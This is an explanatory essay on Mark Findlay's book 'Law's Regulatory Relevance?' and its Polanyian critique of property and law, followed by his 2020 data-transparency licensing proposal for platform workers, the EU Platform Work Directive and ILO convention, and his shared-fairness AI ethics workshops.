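# Mark Findlay's "Law's Regulatory Relevance?" and its application to governing AI

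## The 2017 book: property, markets and law's loss of regulatory power

*Law's Regulatory Relevance?* (2017) is a book by the legal scholar Mark Findlay on property, markets and the weakening of law. Findlay argues that lawmakers and courts have directed law toward protecting property as a market commodity, that law has lost much of its power to regulate as a result, and that it can regain that power by serving the ties between people. When he published *Regulatory Worlds* (2014) with Si Wei Lim, Findlay was a professor of law at Singapore Management University (SMU) and of criminal justice at the University of Sydney. He later directed SMU's Centre for AI and Data Governance, and from 2020 he wrote on AI and data.

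The fullest public account of the book is the description by its publisher, Edward Elgar. Library catalogues reproduce this description, and Findlay's university repository has a shorter version. There appear to be no public chapter abstracts and no journal reviews. Findlay's writings from the years before and after the book show how he was thinking, and he indicates what the book covers in two footnotes from 2020.

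### Regulation, embedding and property

Scholars of regulation use the word for any sustained ordering of behaviour, whether by law, markets, communities or technology, while in ordinary speech it means the rules that a government agency writes and enforces. A village custom about who may fish where is regulation in the scholarly sense, and so is a password screen. According to the abstract of *Regulation* (2017), an article in *Social and Legal Studies*, the concept requires a wider view of norms than one that treats law as command. Law is then one regulator among several and can lose influence to the others, which is why Findlay can ask whether it is still relevant.

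The book's vocabulary for markets comes from Karl Polanyi, the economic historian who wrote *The Great Transformation* (1944). Polanyi called land, labour and money fictitious commodities because people trade them as goods although nobody produced them for sale. Labour is human activity, land is a piece of nature and money is a token of purchasing power. Tamanaha, in *Asian Land Conflicts and the Great Transformation*, reports that Polanyi thought turning these three into market commodities was the most consequential modern change. Before it, on Polanyi's account, markets were part of other institutions, or "embedded" in them. Suthersanen, in *Creativity, Pluralism and Fictitious Narratives*, reads Polanyi as claiming both that the economy was embedded in social relations and that it should be.

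Findlay and Lim (2014), in *Relevance of the Regulatory State in North/South Intersections*, illustrate the difference with two markets. In one, local people buy the goods they live on, and social bonds still shape the bargain. In the other, traders deal in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, and no particular community has any influence over the exchange.

*Embedding the Land Market* (Shepherd and Wargent, 2023) takes Polanyi's core contention to be that economic behaviour cannot be separated from social, political and cultural relations. If so, no market is ever disembedded, which is a weakness in the metaphor. Findlay and Lim accept a version of this view from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who holds that all exchange is embedded and that economic development changes only the kind of embedding, but they still write about disembedded markets. Williams,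 who studies the economic sociology of law, objects that careless use of the word separates economy, law and society, which it is supposed to join. Re-embedding therefore makes more sense as a proposal about which relationships should govern a market than as a return of the market to society in general, and such a proposal has to name those relationships.

Findlay proposes communitarian governance, which the publisher lists among the book's themes. It starts from a community's shared ties and duties and puts them ahead of individual rights or market exchange. His 2014 article with Lim applies the idea to poorer countries whose state institutions work badly. Findlay and Lim argue that reformers there should strengthen existing social bonds instead of replacing them with fragile copies of Northern state agencies. They acknowledge that such bonds have drawbacks as well as benefits. Drawing on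 the sociologist Michael Woolcock, they note that a group also needs outside links so that it can resist its members' claims when those claims threaten its economic survival.

The remaining idea is property, which in everyday talk means a thing somebody owns. Many lawyers describe it as a bundle of rights, such as the rights to use, exclude and sell. A third view treats it as a relation between people with regard to a thing. On this view, my owning a bicycle means that other people have a duty to leave it alone and that a court will enforce that duty. Scholars still disagree about which view to adopt. *Paddy Ireland Against the Property Status Quo* (Meng, 2025) reviews a book in which the British legal academic Paddy Ireland attacks a "new essentialism" that has gone back to defining property by things and ownership. Ireland argues that this misdescribes how property works in modern capitalism.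 The relational view makes room for Findlay's argument, because if property consists of duties between people, lawmakers can change those duties without violating some natural fact of ownership.

### From scarcity to criminal law and back to social ties

The publisher's description of the book begins with a dominant economic model that "values property through scarcity". In this model, goods have a price because there is not enough for everyone, and law protects the owner's power to exclude others. A loaf of bread is physically scarce, but a digital file is scarce only if somebody makes it so.

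Suppose a studio spends £1 million on a film and sells downloads at £10, while each extra copy costs a fraction of a penny. If anyone may copy the file, competition drives the price down towards that fraction. Only copyright or a technical lock holds it at £10. At that price, a viewer who would have paid £3 goes without, although supplying another copy would have cost almost nothing. Economists call such goods non-rivalrous, since one person's use leaves as much for the next. *From Property to Power*, a paper on personal data, lists this trait among the reasons data fits badly into categories made for oil or land. The argument for the £10 price is that without it the studio may never recover its £1 million. Any scheme for loosening scarcity needs to answer that argument, but the publisher's description of Findlay's book does not.

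Findlay next discusses new "waves of property access and use". People who copy, share or stream something use it without buying it, and every copy that circulates outside the market reduces the scarcity that gave the original its price. Lawmakers and owners respond with the conventional instruments of theft and intellectual property law, and treat the new uses as attacks on property that the criminal law should repel.

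These instruments fit digital goods awkwardly. English theft law requires property that can be stolen and an intention to deprive the owner of it permanently, but someone who copies a file leaves the original in place. English lawyers also disagree over whether a file is property. In *The New Things* (2022), Michels and Millard accept that mere information is not property, but argue that a file is a distinct virtual object that the law could recognise as a third kind of thing, alongside tangible objects and legal claims such as debts. Seng and Low reply in *Data Objects: New Things or No Thing More Than Ignis Fatuus* (2024) that simple digital files are not property. If they are right, a person who copies one without permission may infringe copyright but does not commit theft.

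A footnote in Findlay and Seah's *Data Imperialism* (2020) records that the 2017 book turns the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon's aphorism "property is theft" against the commodification of digitised property. Another footnote cites the book on new arrangements for access to property and on how the commodification of property is valued. These notes are the closest thing to a public summary of the book by Findlay himself. Proudhon did not want to abolish all private holdings. *Proudhon and the Labour Theory of Property* explains that his alternative was "possession", a form of private property based on the claim that only people produce, so workers rather than the owners of capital should have what their labour makes. In 2020 Findlay and Seah extended the aphorism to platforms that make money from personal data about their workers.

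Karl Marx objected to Proudhon's slogan "property is theft" on the grounds that theft presupposes property, so the slogan relies on the institution it condemns. In *Digital Proudhonism*, Mueller uses Marx's critique to oppose a current in internet politics that, in Mueller's view, mystifies the internet's effects on politics and industry. Findlay can answer Marx's objection because he wants property to be a social relation again, rather than to do without it. "Theft" can then mean the breach of an obligation between people, which requires no prior owner in the market sense. This defence is an inference from Findlay's general position, since the footnote shows only that he used the aphorism.

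The description then refers to "law's failing regulatory capacity", especially where it criminalises attacks on property, but does not explain why it is failing. A likely reason is that when millions of people break a law, police and courts reach only a few of them, and the rest learn that it is rarely enforced. David Llewelyn of King's College London makes a related point in an endorsement that the publisher prints. He writes that younger generations see property law's role in the digital world as increasingly irrelevant, and that national regulators struggle like King Canute against global flows of information.

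Subscription streaming complicates this part of the argument. Services such as Spotify and Netflix replaced the sale of copies with access, as Findlay expected people to want, but they still depend on copyright licences, contracts and technical locks. They widened access but maintained scarcity by charging a monthly fee. New ways of using property therefore do not by themselves weaken law's control over it, and may only shift regulation from the criminal courts to licence agreements.

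In the last step, law recovers by strengthening social ties, which "will in turn restore property as social relations". Law therefore changes first and property follows. The description contains no example of such a law. One candidate from outside the book is the General Public License, a standard licence for free software. It uses copyright, which normally serves to exclude others, to require anyone who distributes a modified program to give recipients the same freedom to use and change it. Findlay's later chapter *Property Abandoned* (2020) takes a similar direction, with a stated vision of enabling access instead of perpetuating the protection of rights. He later carried this preference into his work on data.

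Findlay criticizes neoliberal economics, but he does not oppose markets. In the book's description, law helps "new pathways of market power", which is an odd phrase for such a critic. His article with Seah suggests what he may have meant. They hope to disperse market power among participants who now have little of it, and they describe their purpose as compatible with profit.

Findlay stretches Polanyi's terms. The abstract of *Property Abandoned* treats property in general as a fictitious commodity, and the law bookseller Wildy's version of the 2017 book's description uses similar language. By Polanyi's definition, a commercial film is an ordinary commodity, because a studio makes it to sell. Location data from a driver's phone fits the definition of a fictitious commodity much better, since nobody drives to produce it. The concept therefore suits only some parts of the information economy,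 and the case against copyright in a film has to rest instead on the harm of excluding people from it.

### Seven chapters and three fields of application

The chapter titles suggest that the book follows the same course. "Law and the New Normal: Reimagining Property" opens the book. "Criminalising Property" and "Liberating Property" seem to contrast criminal punishment with wider access. "Property Bonded" could refer to social bonds or to bonded labour, since Findlay had written about both social bonds and exploited workers. "Property Resisted" presumably covers the social resistance that the publisher mentions. The remedy seems to come in the last two chapters, "Re-embedding Original Property through Repositioned Law" and "Property as the Social".

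The publisher promises detailed empirical case studies on the information economy, free-trade exploitation and terrorist violence, but identifies no specific cases. It ties the information economy most closely to the thesis, through theft and intellectual property. For the other two fields, earlier work shows the sort of material Findlay had available.

Findlay had already written about exploitation in the context of migrant labour. *Property, Labour and Legal Regulation* (2015) compared the European Union with ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, and examined how undervalued work and insecure migration status reinforce each other in disembedded markets. In the abstract, Findlay criticises the "chronic complicity" of private property arrangements in this and proposes wider access and inclusion, so that work becomes a social bond in which workers take part. A conference paper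 from the same year, Findlay and Lim's *Migrant Labour and the Failure of Legal Regulation*, covered Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines and examined how contract law and the law of agency treat migrants at each stage of their journey. Findlay and Lim concluded that the prevailing laissez-faire approach was producing unsustainable economies and would dangerously widen existing gaps in wealth. Migrant labour differs a good deal from the digital file as a case, because the commodity is labour, one of Polanyi's original three, the law at issue is contract, and scarcity plays little part. In both cases, however, law secures the stronger party's position in an exchange and leaves the weaker party with little say.

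Terrorist violence is the hardest field to connect with property. In their 2014 article, Findlay and Lim observed that governments had used the duty to report financial transactions, a tool of economic regulation, in the war on terror. They argued that once economic regulation serves collective security, people can no longer judge it only by its contribution to wealth. Here a regulatory tool changes purpose, which is a theme of the 2017 book. It is unclear from the book's description whether the book uses this example or instead argues that states treat political violence as they treat attacks on property.

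The only visible responses to the book are two endorsements. Llewelyn says that Findlay admits to tackling "heavy analytical questions" and recommends the book to readers whether or not they agree with its answers. David Wall of the University of Leeds praises it for placing law among relationships of power, property and market economy, and for challenging existing assumptions about them. Publishers solicit such endorsements, and neither writer discusses a case study.

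### Is law returning to communal use, or should it?

According to the publisher's description, the book is about how law "should reposition itself" and, one sentence later, about how law "is returning to its communal utility". In Wildy's version, Findlay seeks to expose that return, as though it were already under way but hidden. Recommending a change requires a reason for it and somebody able to bring it about, whereas showing that law is already returning requires examples of statutes, judgments or enforcement practice that used to favour exclusion and now favour access.

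Polanyi's history offers one way to reconcile the two. He described a double movement, in which the spread of markets provokes a countermovement by people who want protection from them, and law can serve either side. Under this model, Findlay could both report early signs of a countermovement and urge lawmakers to join it. The chapter order, which puts resistance before repositioned law, fits this reading but does not prove it.

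Findlay's later work leans towards recommendation. According to its publisher, his *Globalisation, Populism, Pandemics and the Law* advocates a return to law's humanist ideology, with law as an agent of change "unburdened from its current market functionality". If law still served that market function when he wrote the later book, the return he had described in 2017 was at best incomplete. The 2017 book's thesis is easier to defend as a proposal than as an established trend, because there is no published case evidence for the return. Even as a proposal, the idea of a return assumes that law once served communal ends and later stopped.

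### The legal institutionalist objection

Legal institutionalists, including Simon Deakin, Geoffrey Hodgson and Katharina Pistor, argue that law constitutes capitalist markets rather than only restraining markets that already exist. Shares, patents, mortgages and companies exist because courts and statutes give them effect. On this view, calling law irrelevant seems to misunderstand what markets are.

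Hodgson's *The Muddled Mystique of Karl Polanyi* finds a related mistake in Polanyi, Findlay's main source. Hodgson argues that Polanyi pays too little attention to the institutions that markets require, such as property, contract law and a system of enforcement, and that a modern market economy needs a state to constitute it as well as to maintain it. Pistor's *The Code of Capital* provides the history. According to the review in The New York Review of Books, English lawyers kept the landed elite rich by combining modern individual property rights with feudal restrictions on the transfer of land, and protected landowners even from their creditors. In 1851 Lord Campbell told the House of Lords that the country solicitors were an estate of the realm more powerful than either house of Parliament.

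That episode also matters for Findlay's idea of a return to a communal period. If solicitors were already using law to shield private wealth in the mid-nineteenth century, law served property long before neoliberalism, and Findlay needs to say when and where that period existed. He might answer that customary and local law was communal, which would fit his 2014 interest in societies where the state never did most of the regulating. In that case, his remedy would not be to restore English or European state law.

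Recent decades give the objection more support. Lohmann (2017), in *Neoliberalism, Law and Nature*, finds that the neoliberal state grew, and that its growth came with more written law and sweeping legal innovations in property, trade, investment and criminality. *Exploring the Legal Making of the European Digital Economy* criticises accounts that place technology companies beyond the law's reach, including Shoshana Zuboff's claim that surveillance capitalism thrives on lawlessness. Such accounts help to find gaps to fill, but they draw attention away from the law that helped to build the industry.

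Findlay's natural reply would be that he objects to law's purpose, not its quantity. He comes close to saying this in another book, *Property, Labour and Legal Regulation*, whose abstract concludes that "not simply more regulatory activity" but its reversion from market interests to human values will advance sustainability. In the 2020 abstract he calls law "an agent of scarcity" and says that it has been commodified as a force for disembedding, which implies that law is active. Applying this reply to the 2017 book is an inference, but a fair one, since the publisher's description says he criticises "law's regulatory commodification" there too. On this reading, he agrees with the legal institutionalists that law makes markets, but thinks it makes them for the wrong ends.

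Others share Findlay's complaint. Adams (2024), reviewing *The Law of Political Economy* (edited by Poul Kjaer, 2020), finds the contributors agreed that law was once independent enough to subordinate private power to wider social interests. They argue that this independence eroded as law came to support market objectives instead of qualifying them. Adams then asks whether this is a real breakdown in the separation of politics from economics or another arrangement within capitalism that happens to favour capital. Findlay's answer matters for his remedy because, if the change is an ordinary shift in the balance of power, lawmakers could reverse much of it through ordinary reform and would not need a general theory of re-embedding.

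The answer from purpose meets only part of the objection. The publisher's phrase about failing regulatory capacity concerns whether law works, and a law can serve the wrong ends very effectively, as the country solicitors did. Findlay must also show that law fails even to protect property, at least when it relies on criminal penalties. That claim is empirical, and it could be true of file-sharing but false of land or patents. Comparing compliance before and after a new offence came into force would help to test it.

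## 2020: platform workers' data and a licensing proposal

In May 2020 Findlay and Josephine Seah, a research associate at SMU's Centre for AI and Data Governance, wrote *Data Imperialism*, a paper about people who find work through an app, such as Uber drivers and food couriers. A version of it became a chapter, "Revaluing labour? Secondary data imperialism in platform economies", in Findlay and Ford's 2022 collection, *Regulatory insights on artificial intelligence*.

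Findlay and Seah cite the 2017 book in three footnotes. Two concern access to property and Proudhon, and the third supports their statement that law is "part of neoliberal collusion". They were answering the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck, who had asked whether civil law could replace labour law in new kinds of workplace. Findlay and Seah accept that a statute can force a company to open its records or protect workers' privacy, but they doubt that public or private law can disperse power in a market unless the people in that market also take part in regulating it.

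Findlay and Seah do not restate the book's theory, so the claim that their proposal applies it is an inference. The best support for it is a passage on embedding, where they quote the sociologist Alex Wood and his colleagues, who found that gig workers' labour stays embedded in their personal networks but has become detached from the cultural and legal norms that would limit its commodification. Findlay and Seah argue that giving workers access to surveillance data would slow this detachment.

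### What platforms collect

A delivery platform takes a commission on each order. It also collects secondary data, a by-product of the work, such as where the rider went, how long she waited and how the customer rated her. It can use this data to predict demand or sell it to another company. In Platform Labor's *On Data Assets and Meta-platforms*, the researcher Niels van Doorn called this "dual value production" because the platform profits from both the service and the data about it. Findlay and Seah argue that data feeds on labour like a parasite and is overtaking it as a source of profit, but they give no revenue figures. If platforms earn little from selling such data, opening it up would redistribute less money than they imply, though workers could still use it to check their pay.

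Workers lack the basic facts they need to judge what their labour is worth. Findlay and Seah cite research on Uber which found that drivers did a great deal of unpaid work to check that the company had calculated their pay correctly. Workers also do not know what personal data the app produces about them or who buys it, and they must accept the surveillance to get work.

Findlay found the same ignorance in a later paper with Mabel Choo, *Platform Workers, Data Dominion and Challenges to Work-life Quality*. They used published accounts of gig workers' experiences to try to learn how the workers viewed regulation. Choo and Findlay concluded that workers knew too little about the marketing of their data for anyone to expect detailed opinions on how to regulate it. They also admitted that many of their suggestions were declaratory and needed empirical modelling.

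### From the licence to the negotiation table

The proposed remedy adapts enforced self-regulation, which John Braithwaite put forward in 1982 to control corporate crime. Under this model, firms write their own rules, and an outside agency approves and enforces them. Findlay and Seah add automatic information sharing because Braithwaite recognised that power inside organisations is unequal.

The proposed model begins with a state agency that licenses platforms and makes data transparency a condition of the licence. The agency surveys the personal data that platforms produce automatically through transactions and surveillance, drawing on the skills of data protection authorities and the cooperation of the platforms. It then takes advice on technology for returning that data to the people it describes.

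Before the agency grants a licence, each platform must agree with its workers on internal guidelines for how it will use the data. The agency approves the guidelines and may audit compliance at random. These rules apply whether the workers are legally employees, contractors or franchisees, so their employment status doesn't have to be settled first.

The guidelines also set up information looping, in which software regularly prompts workers about activity in their data. Findlay and Seah call this AI-assisted, by which they mean ordinary background algorithms like those that run search engines and news feeds. Workers receive only their own data, to limit intrusion on privacy, and trends across the workforce appear only as aggregates. The agency teaches workers how to find and analyse what they receive.

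Findlay and Seah expect openness to cause more disputes in the short term. Each licensed platform must therefore run a "negotiation table" where the parties can mediate disagreements over data, and the agency can intervene if mediation fails. Over time, as platforms come to see the benefits, regulators move from command and control towards enforced self-regulation.

A hypothetical rider named Mei delivers meals for a licensed platform. In one week she is online for 40 hours and earns $480. The app advertises earnings of $16 an hour, which is accurate for the 30 hours she spent on deliveries. Her weekly data message also lists the 10 hours she spent waiting. Using what she learned in the agency's training, she includes those hours and calculates that she made $12 an hour. She also learns from the message that the platform sold restaurant waiting times, including hers, to a property company.

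Aggregate data for the district show that riders with similar hours waited six hours on average. Mei may have chosen bad locations, or the system may be sending her worse jobs. She raises the question in negotiations and asks that the platform pay for long waits.

The platform can still refuse to pay. Mei has gained facts and a hearing, and her bargaining position now depends on what the agency does next. Findlay and Seah allow for penalties where necessary, but they do not say which breaches would lead a platform to lose its licence. They leave who pays for the software to arbitration between the agency and the platforms.

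### Bargaining, ownership and audits

Mei might take the complaint to a trade union. Findlay and Seah say that collective bargaining still matters but risks "anachronism". Platform workers are scattered and isolated, which makes them hard to organise, and a global company can outlast bargaining that is tied to one place and time. Unions also built their strength on disputes over productive work, whereas platforms value workers partly for their data, so a union could win a pay rise without changing the trade in data.

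Unions can bargain over data too, which weakens that last argument. Bot Populi's *Restructuring the platform economy* describes a Digital Bargaining Hub run by Public Services International, a global union federation, with sample clauses on workplace technology. Findlay and Seah also note in their preface that Fairwork, a project that rates platforms, found no sign during the COVID-19 pandemic that platforms were engaging with worker associations, even where those groups had made demands or gone on strike. This is a reason to doubt that platforms would bargain, but it is equally a reason to doubt that they would settle data guidelines with workers, and only the licence makes agreement on guidelines more likely than bargaining.

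The next alternative is data ownership. Findlay and Seah accept an argument that data becomes valuable when somebody captures it and puts it to a particular use. On that view, a rider's raw location trail would be worth very little to her even if she owned it. They would rather contest who receives data, and how easily, than who owns it.

Later events give this some support. Bot Populi reports that a challenge by Worker Info Exchange to the automated dismissal of taxi drivers led an Amsterdam court to fine Uber in October 2023. The organisation uses access rights under European and British privacy law. Its founder, James Farrar, says data showing how an algorithm directs a driver could also serve as evidence of an employment relationship. The drivers did not have to own the data to use it this way, although they did have to go to court.

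Findlay and Seah are also wary of relying on audits of algorithms. They want regulators to examine an algorithm's decisions and the information it processes rather than its mathematics. They complain that proposals for algorithmic regulation often fail to say whom the regulation should benefit, and that people can mistake an accurate system for a fair one. In a footnote, they concede that formal auditing may eventually be necessary.

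In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders who missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. A rider who saw only her own record might notice that she was getting fewer shifts but not learn why. Combined data from many riders might reveal the pattern, but somebody would still have to know the rule, or infer it from many cases, to show that the system treated a strike like any other absence.

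### Self-regulation that starts with the state

Findlay and Seah call their scheme "governed self-regulation", even though no platform may operate without the state's permission. They mean that outside norms bind the market's players and that the process must be participatory, transparent and accountable. The name also fits Braithwaite's model, which always included an enforcer.

The later move away from command is harder to defend. Findlay and Seah offer no test for deciding when a platform has earned lighter supervision. They rely on Braithwaite's observation that most participants, after some initial apprehension, see the benefit of complying voluntarily, and they say they lack the space to explain the process further. They also hope customer campaigns will put reputational pressure on platforms. Yet by their own account, platforms profit from data because the trade is hidden, which gives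 them a standing reason to resist.

The other danger is capture, which usually means that a regulated industry bends its regulator to its own interests. Findlay and Seah use the word more widely. They worry that "ill-informed and data-starved" participants will fall under the influence of those who hold more data, and they count outside regulators among the possible captors. They propose informing workers early and having government agencies and labour organisations guarantee them a place in designing and running the scheme. This protects workers from capture more than it protects the agency, which depends on the platforms' cooperation for its first survey and then reviews guidelines that the platforms helped to write. Random audits would help only if the agency had enough staff and expertise to interpret the findings.

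Drawing on research in Malaysia, Uchiyama and Woodcock (2025) argue in *Platform parasitism* that platform companies gain power from regulation by working within it. Companies write self-regulatory guidelines, form industry associations and interpret their own duties of transparency, and so help design the rules. Findlay and Seah's model would give them an official opportunity to do this.

Uchiyama and Woodcock interviewed 16 ride-hailing drivers and nine food-delivery riders in and around Kuala Lumpur in 2023 and 2024, for 15 to 30 minutes each. They also interviewed five legal experts in April 2025. One driver said Grab, the leading ride-hailing company there, took a 20 per cent commission and never disclosed the basis for it. Another said its pay system changed abruptly and only the company knew the rules. Drivers shared information in Facebook and WhatsApp groups to make up for what they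 weren't told.

These interviews are good evidence of the information gap that Findlay and Seah describe. They are weaker evidence of capture, because a driver can report that a pay formula is secret but is unlikely to know how a company influences officials. Uchiyama and Woodcock also sorted the answers under three headings taken from their own theory, so the study illustrates the theory more than it tests it. Still, Malaysia already had explicit rules for ride-hailing and delivery when they did the research, and pay remained opaque, so a licensing system has to require disclosure specifically. According to ISIS Malaysia, a policy institute, Malaysia's Act on gig work requires human review of some automated decisions but does not create a full system of transparency and data protection for algorithmic control.

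### Workers who want different things

The model also assumes that a platform can agree on one set of guidelines with its workers. In *‘You are you and the app. There’s nobody else.’* (2023), Stein, Vizgirda and colleagues reported a study, based mainly at Oxford, that came close to testing this assumption. They showed eleven platform workers the schema for Uber's driver data, the list of fields and tables that the company supplies when drivers request their data under European law. In three exercises, the workers rearranged the schema to suit their own needs, weighed privacy against usefulness and looked for ways to handle conflicts between the two. The workers then described the roles and institutions that a collective store of their data would need.

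The workers handled these decisions capably, which supports Findlay and Seah's belief that people can use such data once someone explains it. But their designs conflicted and were sometimes mutually exclusive, and their personal views on who should see which data differed widely. Eleven people are too few to show how common each view is among drivers, but their disagreement shows that workers may not have a single position to present, and that somebody will have to decide whose preferences go into the guidelines.

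Stein and colleagues are more radical. They see little reason for platforms to cooperate, and they propose tools with which small groups of workers could build their own data institutions. Such groups face a "cold start" problem, because pooled data is of little use until many people have joined. Bot Populi describes Driver's Seat, a cooperative in the United States that has tried to build such an institution. It helps drivers analyse their work data, sells insights to city authorities for transport planning and shares the profits among its members. However, Bot Populi warns that such cooperatives may not be viable because platforms control the data and infrastructure. A licence that obliged platforms to hand over data in a usable form would ease this problem, so the two approaches could work together.

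Findlay himself became somewhat more favourable to organised labour. Choo and Findlay (2021), in *Data Reuse and its Impacts on Digital Labour Platforms*, write that organising is giving gig workers a way to assert their own priorities for data. They connect this to digital self-determination, an idea Findlay was then developing. But they consider organising and open-access schemes insufficient without public campaigns to tell people how companies reuse their data.

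### The European directive and the ILO convention

The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Only four met the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the Directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, so for most of them the new duties are not yet part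 of national law.

The Directive is stricter than Findlay and Seah's model on decisions about work. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers can contest decisions that affect their conditions, a right the European Commission stressed in a statement reported in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Haász notes that the Directive also bans platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state. Findlay and Seah would have left such questions to each platform's guidelines.

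The Directive comes closest to Findlay and Seah's model where it requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before changing their systems and to give workers a private channel to communicate and organise. It therefore relies on organised labour, which Findlay and Seah thought might be out of date, partly because they saw platform workers as too isolated to organise. The private channel is meant to reduce that isolation.

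Regulators have already acted without the Directive. In August 2026 the Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. A fine that large counts against the general claim that law has lost its power over platforms. But it came only after drivers had lost their work, whereas a licence would set the terms before a platform took anyone on.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it, Bot Populi reports, and Australia, Canada, India, Japan and the United Kingdom abstained. The treaty, the ILO's *Convention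 concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), takes effect twelve months after two member states register their ratifications, so it cannot be in force before June 2027. It will bind only the countries that ratify it, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026).

Like the 2020 model, the Convention protects platform workers whatever their employment status and requires accessible ways to resolve disputes. States must require platforms to tell workers, before they start, about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work. After a significant adverse decision, a worker may ask for a written explanation, and also for a review if the platform has withheld money or closed the account. The platform must have "appropriate human involvement" in these responses, which is a looser requirement than the European rule that a human must decide.

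The Convention deals with secondary data more cautiously. Platforms may process personal data for the legitimate purpose they collected it for, but may not process it further in ways incompatible with the rights in the Convention. That could block some sales of workers' data, but no article requires a platform to tell workers who buys their data. States must also protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and a company could try to use that clause to keep its buyers secret. Findlay and Seah had foreseen this conflict and wanted access routes that took trade secrets into account, but they did not specify what companies could keep secret.

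The Convention differs from information looping mainly in that workers have to act first. It gives them a right to request their data and to have it corrected or erased, so Mei would have to suspect that her waiting time mattered before she asked for the record of it. Under the 2020 model, she would receive the figure every week without asking.

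## From AI ethics to community participation and enforceable law, from 2020

In May 2020, the month of their platform proposal, Findlay and Seah also published the paper *An Ecosystem Approach to Ethical AI and Data Use*. Governments and companies had by then issued dozens of codes listing principles such as transparency, fairness and the avoidance of harm, and Anna Jobin and colleagues had compared 84 of them. Findlay and Seah (2020) complained that such principles start with ministries and senior managers and seldom reach the people who build the software. Their "ecosystem" includes those people as well as the clients who commission an AI system and the users who rely on it to make decisions.

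Findlay and Seah's main example was Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, which the data protection agency first issued in 2019. The voluntary framework asks organisations to make AI-assisted decisions explainable, transparent and fair, and suggests practices for areas such as human oversight. Findlay and Seah objected that it gives the work to senior managers and is of little immediate use to engineers and developers. They also repeated the common charge that voluntary ethics helps the technology companies that wrote many of the codes to fend off legislation, which critics call "ethics washing".

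Findlay and Seah thought law would still be needed even with better ethics. They wrote that ethics could not replace strategies "that demand compulsory compliance", and that nobody should be satisfied with voluntary codes for major decisions about freedom and civil liberties. Findlay's later calls for enforceable law therefore develop a view he already held in 2020, although this paper's practical proposal concerned ethics.

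### Shared fairness

The proposal, "shared fairness", makes everyone involved in a decision responsible for its fairness. For example, a team building a credit-scoring system must decide whether to use applicants' postcodes. The engineer may assume a compliance officer will check for discrimination, while the officer may assume the client already has. Under shared fairness, all three must satisfy themselves that the choice is fair and cannot leave the question to a designated fairness officer. Findlay and Seah tie the duty to particular decisions so that it does not become a responsibility of everyone for everything.

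They chose fairness because people can recognise it in context without an agreed definition. They acknowledge that fair procedures and fair outcomes may differ, but say that "Fair remains fair". This dismisses the difference too quickly. Suppose the bank lends to anyone whose estimated risk of default is below 10 per cent, and 60 per cent of applicants from one district pass this test but only 40 per cent from another. The bank is treating applicants with equal risk equally, but to approve half of the applicants from each district, it would have to set a different cut-off for each. The engineer and the client could both be sincere about fairness and still disagree about which policy to adopt.

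Findlay and Seah wanted practitioners to discuss such questions with each other. Participants first describe their work with AI, then compare their own idea of ethics with their employer's and with a published list of principles. They then discuss hypothetical cases and look for wording that would make sense in their jobs. Findlay and Seah modelled this process on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of how norms emerge from reasoned discussion free of coercion, though few workplaces meet that condition.

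### What the practitioners said

Findlay and Seah (2020), in *Conversations on Ethical AI*, list four practitioners at their first workshop, on 2 March 2020. The two young practitioners were a software engineer at an online marketplace and someone who helped organisations automate routines. The other two had long experience, one in marketing and data management and the other in banking. The banker had advised on the Monetary Authority of Singapore's principles for AI in finance, the sort of code that the project was criticising.

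One participant said that organisations have an ethics code the way they have a motto. Another doubted the use of any principle beyond transparency, fairness and avoiding harm, and said that sustainability was not an AI question. One participant thought that ethics shifts with profit and competition, while another thought that companies would probably behave worse without competitors. When Findlay and Seah described a client who supplies biased policing data and refuses to identify the bias, participants suggested cleaning the data or building the system on more abstract data. Nobody mentioned the fairness toolkits that IBM and Google had launched and promoted.

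The most telling comment comes from the wider set of workshops, where a participant described noticing that colleagues were breaking a protocol for transferring data and raising concerns. Everyone carried on, including the people who had drafted the rules, because no feasible transfer would have satisfied both the protocol and the contract. The participant understood the rule, saw the breach and spoke up, which is all that shared fairness requires, but there was nobody with the power to stop the transfer or change the contract. This is better evidence for enforceable law than for more conversation.

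This is still only one story. The pilot ran from November 2019 to April 2020 and included people from a multinational technology company, consultancies and state-sponsored developers. Findlay and Seah had promised confidentiality and did not publish the number of participants. They did not seek a representative sample and call any wider application "speculative". Their workshops can show that some practitioners feel contract pressure and find ethical language inaccessible, but not how many. Findlay and Seah also did not follow up with participants at work to see whether the conversations had changed a decision.

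The method also depends on managers, who must let their staff take part and may not want to share power. Findlay and Seah suggested telling managers that an ethical reputation attracts good recruits. One organisation approved the exercise because it might benefit internal training. Findlay and Seah also considered letting managers attend, but recognised that junior staff would then speak less freely.

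"Grassroots" in this project meant software professionals, with users to follow in later work. One participant wanted to involve ordinary people earlier, saying this would reduce public resistance to visual recognition. Findlay took up that idea in his next programme.

### AI in Community

Findlay's Centre launched "AI in Community" in June 2021. Singapore Management University (2021) announced that communities would take part in "the important stages of AI creation and deployment". Community attitudes would influence an app's design. Once the app was in use, people would be able to see what the AI did and why, have a say in the data it produced and discuss where it was appropriate. A rejected job applicant, for example, might discover that an automated system had relied on incorrect information and have it corrected. In a talk that November, Findlay also wanted communities to determine the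 priorities and principles for AI, according to IEAI, an AI ethics institute in Munich.

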